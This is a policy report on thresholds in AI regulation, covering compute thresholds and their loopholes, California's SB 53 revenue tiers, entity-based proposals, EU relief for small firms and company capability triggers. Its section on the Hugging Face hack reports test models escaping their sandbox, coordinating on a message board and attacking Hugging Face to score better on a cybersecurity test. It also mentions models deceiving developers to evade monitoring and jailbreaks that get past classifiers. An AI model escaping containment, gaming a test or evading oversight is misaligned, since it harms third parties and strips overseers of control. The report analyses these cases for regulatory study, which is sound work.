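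Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) notes that Falcon 180B, a large open model from September 2023, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out seven months later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. A small model can still use a lot of compute if it trains on more text, and Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Even so, by the $6ND$ formula it needed only $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's $3.8 \times 10^{24}$.

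A 2025 Epoch AI article, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues that lawmakers could keep up with better pre-training algorithms by lowering the compute threshold from time to time. The harder problem, it argues, is that developers are changing how they build models. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Since then, developers have found other ways to spend compute, some of which add much more ability per operation.

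Reasoning training is the main way to make a model much more capable while staying under a compute threshold. OpenAI's o1 model, at its high setting, scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 95% on hard mathematics problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch's best guess was that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute for the reasoning stage. Using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example, because the scores come from the same model at two points in its training. It solved 10% of the problems in a mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. The whole stage used about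 a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. A developer that started from a model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could add a fifth and finish at $9.6 \times 10^{25}$, still under California's threshold of $10^{26}$.

These stages are no longer small. In 2025 Epoch estimated that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and expected that it could soon make up the larger part of the total. Since the American laws count reinforcement learning, this growth should push more models over $10^{26}$ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models evidently stayed below that threshold, at least if McCandlish counted reinforcement learning. A total that counts every operation equally also becomes a poorer guide to ability as the mix of stages changes.

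Developers can also put the compute into a different model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", usually the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. The compute behind a student includes its own training, the teacher's training and the generation of the teacher's outputs. Epoch wrote that current rules typically count only the student's own training, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, presumably for the usual reason that small models are faster and cheaper to run.

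Some other compute is hard to classify. Developers train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI researchers partly credited them for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Epoch, the rules don't count the compute used to train reward models. Developers also use models to check and filter training data. The team behind Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models generate practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes.

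A finished model can become more capable without further training. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a mathematics benchmark on which ten times as many attempts per problem helped about as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, using a thousand times as much compute per problem helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Tools have a similar effect. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to files and external programs, with no increase in training compute.

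Narrow models are the hardest case for a compute threshold, because their danger comes from their data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. It has 40 billion parameters, so the formula puts its training compute at about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 2% of California's threshold. As a precaution, its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Another team could include them without using noticeably more compute. Biden's order set a separate threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 has no such threshold, and it might not cover a biology model trained with more compute, because its definition of a foundation model requires broad training data and general outputs.

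### The Hugging Face hack and SB 53

In July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running many copies of the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 of these agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack to do better on a cybersecurity test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

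SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report any of this. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. Jonathan Snow is a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. He said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

Snow's "threshold" was the law's test for a reportable incident, which is separate from the compute threshold. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

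1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

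OpenAI lost control of its models, but no one has reported any injuries from the hack. The hack was also far too small to count as a catastrophe, which, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The remaining possibility is deception. A strict regulator might have argued that agents that leave a sandbox and coordinate on a message board have got around their developer's controls, and that a cybersecurity test is not designed to provoke this. But the agents attacked Hugging Face, and the law is about deceiving the developer. The regulator would also have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk. California's officials did not take the strict view.

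The definition of an incident was therefore enough to exclude the hack. The compute threshold would also have excluded it if OpenAI trained both models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, because every kind of incident on the list involves a frontier model. In that case, OpenAI would have had nothing to report even if people had died. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This amendment would cover the July hack only if the models were frontier models, which suggests that OpenAI considers them to be above the threshold.

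Lowering the compute threshold would not by itself have made the hack reportable. The legislature had deliberately narrowed both parts of the law. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments excluded models below the threshold and made some kinds of incident count only if they caused actual harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, now thinks Newsom should have signed the stronger bill that came before it.

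California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Two days later, the governor's office published recommendations for new legislation, including wider incident reporting and baseline safety standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

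### Drift and avoidance

The gaps between compute and ability described so far can arise without anyone trying to escape a law. Developers distil models to save money and add reasoning training because it works, and these changes make compute a less accurate proxy for ability. This unintended change is drift, whereas avoidance means that a firm deliberately stays below the threshold. The two can look identical from outside, since a model at $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP may be there by design or by coincidence. McCandlish's statement contains no sign of avoidance, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it.

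Drift and avoidance need different responses. A legislature can correct drift by changing the compute threshold, at least for a while, but a firm that is avoiding the rule will respond to the new threshold too.

Nvidia avoided the thresholds in US export rules for chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processed. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of $312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$.

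By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast at arithmetic as the A100 but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. The rule applied only to chips that met both its arithmetic and link-speed tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links, which hurt customers less than slowing the arithmetic would have. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

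The department closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the data transfer test, so a high processing score alone was enough to bring chips such as the A800 and H800 under the rule. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip, to stop manufacturers from dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the rule's lower tiers began. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China as well.

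A developer has much less reason than Nvidia to design around a threshold. Nvidia stood to lose most of its advanced chip sales in a very large market, while crossing $10^{26}$ FLOP in California brings mostly paperwork. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training a model of that size at about $100 million, so making the model worse to avoid the paperwork would not be worthwhile. The incentive to stay below a threshold grows with the duties above it, such as Illinois's yearly audits or the continuing outside assessment in the FRONTIER Act.

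### Four legal gaps and the proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for ways a developer could keep or increase a model's abilities while staying below a compute threshold. They compared Biden's order, which was then still in force, with the AI Act and SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. They found four techniques that could create loopholes: fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and heavy use of compute when the model is run. SB 53, which came later, closes some of them.

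Suppose that a developer trains a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and fine-tunes it on general data with another $2 \times 10^{25}$. The total is above $10^{26}$, but Biden's order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 would have counted it only for a model that was already above the line. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15. They took a 2% fall in loss as the smallest reliable sign of new general ability, and the compute needed for it is

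$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

times the original, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up. Smaller amounts would stay out of the count, because ordinary fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of pre-training compute and regulators could not follow it all. At the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

California's simpler rule counts all of the developer's later training, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. This is the better fix because, under the 15% rule, a developer could add $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to the $9 \times 10^{25}$ model and pass $10^{26}$ without any of the addition counting, since it is only 12% of the original. Neither rule deals with very efficient fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that markedly improved a language model using 0.1% to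 1% of its original compute.

Model reuse is harder to deal with. It includes distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one, which can surpass it. One model trained this way matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and its final performance was 42% higher. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier model to speed up the training of its successor. In experiments, training was 10 to 15 times faster when the goal was to match the earlier model and two to five times faster when the goal was to beat it. From these results, Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that reuse can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten.

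A developer could get around a compute threshold by training a teacher model above it, keeping that model unreleased, and selling only a distilled student that falls below it. One proposed fix is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold. The other is to divide the threshold by the factor by which reuse cuts training compute, which would give $10^{25}$ operations for reused models in the United States and $10^{24}$ in the EU.

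SB 53 already covers part of this scheme. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model, so training the hidden teacher is enough. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must also send the state an assessment every three months of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without the report that releasing the teacher would require.

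Covering every student model would fix that but would include many models unnecessarily, since a tiny model that runs on a phone may have a very large teacher. The student's developer may also be a different company from the teacher's. A six-person team trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and could not have known how much compute OpenAI had used. Dividing the threshold by ten avoids this problem, but ten is near the top of the range of savings from distillation, and much of the evidence on distillation comes from small, several-year-old models of the BERT family.

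In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the larger result, which learns faster than a new model of the same size. In published experiments, this saved 20% to 76% of the compute. If the developer uses $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for the first stage and $5 \times 10^{25}$ for the expansion, each stage is below $10^{26}$ but the total is above it. The EU's cumulative count and SB 53's phrase "other material modifications" probably both cover this case. Neither law covers a model whose total stays below the threshold only because expansion saved compute. For such models, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a threshold of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the United States, or $2 \times 10^{25}$ to be cautious, and a tenth of those figures in the EU.

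The remaining gap is that no compute threshold in force accounts for inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. Pistillo and Villalobos put normal inference compute for a model trained efficiently with $10^{24}$ FLOP at about $10^{11}$ operations, roughly what it takes to produce one token. They estimated that increasing inference compute 100 to 1,000 times, for instance by sampling many answers and choosing the best, can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, increasing it 100,000 to 1,000,000 times replaces a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

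They proposed converting heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training. If the developer of the $10^{24}$ model runs it at $10^{14}$ operations, a thousand times the normal level, the law would treat it as a model trained with $10^{26}$, well above the EU's threshold. They acknowledged that a regulator would struggle to apply this rule in mathematics and coding, where hundreds of much smaller models might qualify. They also expected the cost of each answer to discourage developers from relying on heavy inference, but reasoning models have made it common, so cost has been a weaker deterrent than they expected. The rule is also hard to apply because customers often choose how much inference a model uses. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer could not know which before release.

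Apart from the 15% rule and the test of the teacher, the repairs share one idea. They multiply training compute by a factor $k$ for the technique used, so that the law compares

$$C_{\text{effective}} = k \times C_{\text{training}}$$

with the threshold. This would track ability better, but developers and regulators would have to agree on $k$ for each technique, and Pistillo and Villalobos took their values from experiments that were not designed to measure it. Real developers also combine techniques. Epoch pointed out that the benefit of reasoning training may depend on the strength of the base model and of the reward model, in which case the factors cannot simply be multiplied together. With several disputed factors in the formula, a company could no longer easily work out its position before training starts, and it would have a new number to argue about.

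### The critics and the case for a crude filter

Hooker argued more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had set their thresholds without showing why danger should begin there. She wrote that many advances "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training compute, so the thresholds don't account for them. She concluded that compute thresholds in their current form were shortsighted and likely to fail. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in 2024 that the EU's threshold gives companies a reason to build models that fall just under it and are no less dangerous.

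Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. He wrote in the veto message that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether systems were used in high-risk settings. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, he called for rules based on empirical study of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

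A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report. An error in coverage matters much less under such a law, so Newsom could accept a crude threshold there after rejecting one that carried heavy duties. The legislature also added a revenue test to keep the heavier of the remaining duties away from small start-ups. SB 53 still leaves out the small, specialised models Newsom had warned about, as SB 1047 would have.

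The best reply to Hooker and Newsom is that a compute threshold limits how many developers have to evaluate their models. Judging a system by its actual risks means finding out what they are, and measuring dangerous capabilities takes money and specialists. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models. Without some cheap filter, each developer would have to test its model or show that it need not. A compute threshold exempts nearly all of them without testing. Despite its criticisms, Epoch thought that the most advanced abilities would probably continue to appear among the models with the most compute, and that a threshold could identify which models deserve a closer look.

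This reply supports having a filter, but not $10^{26}$ FLOP in particular. Pistillo and Villalobos found that by the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and fewer than 40 above $10^{24}$. These figures are two years old and depend on incomplete public data, but they suggest that California's threshold could have been a hundred times lower and exempted almost every small developer. A lower threshold would have covered more of the models that better algorithms and distillation have made powerful, though it would do little about a small biology model trained on dangerous data.

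One of Epoch's suggestions was to regulate organisations instead of counting operations, which would avoid disputes about which kinds of compute to include. Such a rule would still cover a company with a large research budget when its next model needs a tenth of the compute.

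## Thresholds based on the size of the developer

Lawmakers who want to regulate organisations instead of models need a way to measure an organisation's size. California's SB 53 uses annual revenue, and other proposals use research spending, valuation or money raised from investors. SB 53 applies its revenue test only to companies that have also trained a model above its compute threshold, so a company with high revenue that has not trained such a model has no duties under the law.

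### SB 53's two tiers

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has the basic duties to produce the short release report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to ZwillGen, it also may not stop covered employees from disclosing a public danger or a breach of the law.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer whose gross revenue was above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Its release reports must also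 summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. ZwillGen puts the penalty for large developers at up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold.

A company can easily predict its tier, because last year's revenue is fixed by the time the new year begins. However, the tier lags behind growth, so a developer whose revenue jumps from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028.

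The bill originally had no revenue test. In July 2025 a committee of the state assembly added one of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). By September the figure was $500 million. The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened it. The wish to spare start-ups explains the revenue test, but the increase looks more like a political compromise, since a company with $400 million in revenue is hardly a start-up.

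The September amendments also created the lower tier. Their combined effect on a company with a model above the compute threshold depended on its revenue:

| Annual revenue | Before the July amendments | After the July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

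Companies between $100 million and $500 million benefited from the change, while smaller ones lost a complete exemption. The two tiers made the higher threshold less risky, since a company just below it still has to report incidents.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This is best read as a count of likely candidates, because Brookings also thought that no model had yet passed the compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that at least one had.

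### The case for regulating the developer

The fullest argument for entity thresholds comes from the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers because much of the risk comes from how a company works. (Ball has since moved to OpenAI, according to Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*.)

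Some of their examples have little to do with the properties of any model. A company may guard a powerful new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems, or it may quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things. Other risks come from combining models. A company may have one model that is a very capable agent but has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such information. Neither may be especially dangerous alone, but the company's security determines whether the first can get that information from the second.

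Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, since what a drug's maker does later does not usually make drugs that have already left the factory riskier. An AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models after release, and it may use one model to build or monitor the next, so a hidden fault in the first can spread.

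Their approach also avoids having to define a "new model". SB 53 requires a report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version, and it leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered developer report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying. The developer would also report whenever it makes a major decision likely to add substantial risk.

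They gave the example of a trigger that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That spending includes failed training runs, synthetic data and reward models, so no one has to decide whether they count towards a compute total. The authors also expected the figure to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

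The trigger still needs a definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, offered only as an illustration, counts only spending on "advanced" models whose developer aims, among other things, for reasoning comparable to or better than "typical human cognition". A drug company that spends $1.3 billion on AI, half of it on protein models and half on a general research assistant, would have to work out how much of that qualifies. But few companies would have to argue about the definition, because only an estimated five to ten American firms are at the frontier and most of them probably spend far more than $1 billion. The vagueness of "AI" is therefore a much smaller problem here than in the EU's definition, where it affects every bank with a scorecard.

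SB 53 goes part of the way towards this proposal. The framework it requires covers security and internal governance, but only for the developer's frontier models. If Anthropic has one model above $10^{26}$ operations and several below, the framework has to cover only the one above. A spending test with duties for the whole company would cover all of them, including the efficient Claude models that McCandlish described.

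### Small firms, rich start-ups and spin-offs

A small company with a dangerous model falls below almost every entity threshold. For example, a firm of 20 people with $3 million in revenue could train a biology model on the genomes of human viruses using $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. It would be below SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and far below $1 billion in research spending. The California legislature recognized this gap, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

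Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded the same point. They wrote that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they did "not have any very good answer" for the rest. A separate entity rule might work while only a few firms have such models. Once more firms had them, they saw more promise in protecting critical infrastructure than in restricting who may possess a model, which they thought would threaten personal liberty. An entity threshold works best if danger appears first in the richest companies and takes time to reach others.

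Revenue is also a poor measure of a young AI company's resources, because customers may provide only a small fraction of what investors do. Suppose that a laboratory has raised $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has no product. Even if its model is far above the compute threshold, it owes only SB 53's basic duties, and it never has to publish a release report if it keeps the model for internal use. The usual reason for giving large companies more duties is that they can afford a safety team, and so can this laboratory. SB 53 itself describes the intended targets of the upper tier as "well-resourced" developers in the provision that requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions.

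A spending test would cover this laboratory, and several legislatures have considered one. The version of the RAISE Act that passed New York's senate in 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. New York later rewrote the Act to match California's. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

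A proposed ballot initiative in California went further in combining tests. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature on budgets, reviewed it in January 2026. To count as a "frontier AI company", a company would have to do substantial AI research in California, reach a certain scale in "valuation, capital raised, or expenditures" or similar measures, and control AI systems above a capability threshold. A new seven-member commission would set the capability threshold and decide each year which companies to regulate.

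Thresholds based on valuation or capital would cover a laboratory without revenue. But a private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money, and it depends on the mood of investors. The initiative would also let companies affect whether they are covered by moving research out of the state, and the Legislative Analyst's Office noted that they might change their research or investment decisions in response. The commission's power over the capability threshold would make coverage harder to predict. Coverage would matter a great deal to a company near the threshold, because the commission could delay increases in a covered company's AI capabilities and fine it up to 20% of its Californian revenue.

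Splitting a company is a more obvious way around a size threshold. SB 53 deals with the simplest version by adding up the revenue of a developer and its "affiliates", meaning every company that controls it, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. If a retailer with $900 million in revenue puts its AI work in a subsidiary with $10 million, the subsidiary is still a large developer once it passes the compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no such clause. They relied on doctrines that courts and regulators already use to look behind corporate structures, such as the common control tests in banking, and expected evasion to be especially obvious in an industry with so few firms. Applying an express rule on affiliates costs less than litigating a company's motives.

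A real spin-off is harder to deal with, because once the retailer sells its subsidiary to independent investors, nobody controls both companies and the subsidiary's revenue is $10 million again. A large investor's revenue is not counted either if the investor lacks control, even if it pays for most of the computing. The EU's usual definition of a small company is stricter, because it generally adds a proportionate share of the staff and turnover of any business that owns between 25% and 50% of the firm. SB 53 has a further gap if the parent trains a model and gives the finished weights to the spin-off, which may then have no duties until it does substantial training itself.

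### Relief for smaller companies in the EU

The AI Act applies its rules on high-risk systems to small providers too, but it makes some of those rules easier to follow and lowers the fines for breaking them. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. They may file simplified technical documentation, and they get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under official supervision. Firms with fewer than ten employees may also run a simpler quality management system.

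The largest difference is in the fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, it is whichever is lower. An SME with a turnover of €40 million therefore risks at most €1.2 million, but the maximum rises to €15 million if it grows too large to count as an SME.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to soften this step in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal extended the simplified documentation and lower fines to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a company with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fine would fall from €15 million to €4.5 million. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, including the later date for the high-risk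 duties, came from the same package.

This relief is reasonable for paperwork, which costs a small company as much as a large one. It is harder to justify on the basis of risk. A credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects applicants does the same harm to each of them whether its maker has 200 employees or 2,000, although the larger maker probably has more customers.

### French firms with 49 employees

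A size threshold can also change how large companies choose to be. In France, many labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, for example, and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it rose just below the threshold and then dropped sharply, with less than half as many firms at 50 employees as at 49.

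Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen estimated the cost with a model in which better managers run larger firms and the rules act like a tax on firms above the threshold. In the model, some managers who would otherwise employ 55 people stop at 49, and larger firms hire somewhat fewer people. The researchers used the size of the cluster just below the threshold and the shortage of larger firms to estimate that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the welfare loss at 3.4% of GDP in their main estimate, which assumed that French wages could not fall freely, and at 0.9% if wages could.

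Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), writing for France's statistics office, found a much weaker break in social security records than in the tax data, which suggests that part of the cluster consists of firms that reported fewer employees than they had.

AI developers near $500 million in revenue have far less reason to stop growing than French firms with 49 employees. The French firm gives up a few hires by staying small, while an AI company that holds down its revenue gives up the growth its investors are paying for. In return, it avoids publishing the kind of framework that most leading laboratories published before the law required one. A company that triples its revenue can also go from $200 million one year to $600 million the next without ever reporting a figure close to the threshold. And with perhaps eight companies under the law, economists could not find a cluster in the data even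 if one or two companies were holding back.

The reporting problem carries over better. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues". When a developer sells access to its model through a cloud provider, it may record the customer's whole payment or only its own share. Near the threshold, that choice could decide its tier. The French result also applies fairly directly to the EU's relief for SMEs, because Europe has many ordinary software firms and headcount is part of the test. A firm with 249 employees and a high-risk product has a reason to use contractors for its next project.

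### Covering the five fastest laboratories

The incentives would be much stronger under SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a company may use for AI systems that build more capable successors, and make it wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

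A rule that covers the top five companies would make coverage depend on rank. The number covered would stay at five as the industry grows, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more companies. The rule would never need an update for inflation or better algorithms, and the regulator would know how many companies it must supervise. But the number five is unrelated to how many companies are doing dangerous work. If seven laboratories are close to building self-improving systems, the rule misses two of them, and if only two are close, it burdens three others unnecessarily.

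A rank is also hard for a company to predict, because it depends on rivals' secret work. A laboratory in sixth place could come under the cap because two competitors merged, even though its own research had not changed. The company in fifth place would gain by slowing down slightly, or by hiding its progress until another company took its place. If the cap worked, it would slow the top five and help the sixth overtake one of them. Someone would also have to define "fastest", and benchmark scores, research spending and growth in computing power could each produce a different top five.

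Becker may have been estimating how many companies the bill would reach. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the bill applies to "large frontier developers", the term SB 53 uses for its upper tier, and mentions no ranking. Five would be consistent with Brookings' range of five to eight for the existing law. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, identifies the companies at a disadvantage as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would be large developers on either reading. The difference matters more for the next few laboratories. They can check their own accounts to see where they stand under a revenue test, but under a ranking they would also need to know how fast other developers are progressing.

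## Capability triggers in company policies and in law

Under a capability trigger, safeguards depend on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. A developer has to run these tests, whereas it can look up its own revenue. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protection. They could choose what to measure, and most chose capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common kind in companies' safety policies.

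Anthropic calls such a trigger an if-then commitment. The trigger mainly determines how strict the requirements are, since a company that adopts the policy has already accepted that its models are covered. A company without a policy has no triggers.

### From a written threshold to safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic went through the whole process with Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model.

1. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described an ability: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it.
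2. A threat scenario explained how this ability could lead to harm. Anthropic worried mainly about large numbers of people using the model without its protections, probably after someone found a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past them).
3. Anthropic tested the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials with human participants, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, long virology tasks and questions about biological weapons.
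4. The company judged the results. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out.
5. It released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights.

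In one of the trials, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The scores do not measure how likely anyone is to carry out such a plan, so Anthropic had to judge what a 2.5-fold improvement in scores meant for real-world risk. It treated its uncertainty as a reason to apply the stricter safeguards.

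### The same threat in three policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources to make biological weapons. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

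| Policy | Who receives the help | How much help | What it leads to | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | The model can "significantly help" | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High capability | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
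| Google DeepMind, first uplift level | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift" in reference scenarios | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |

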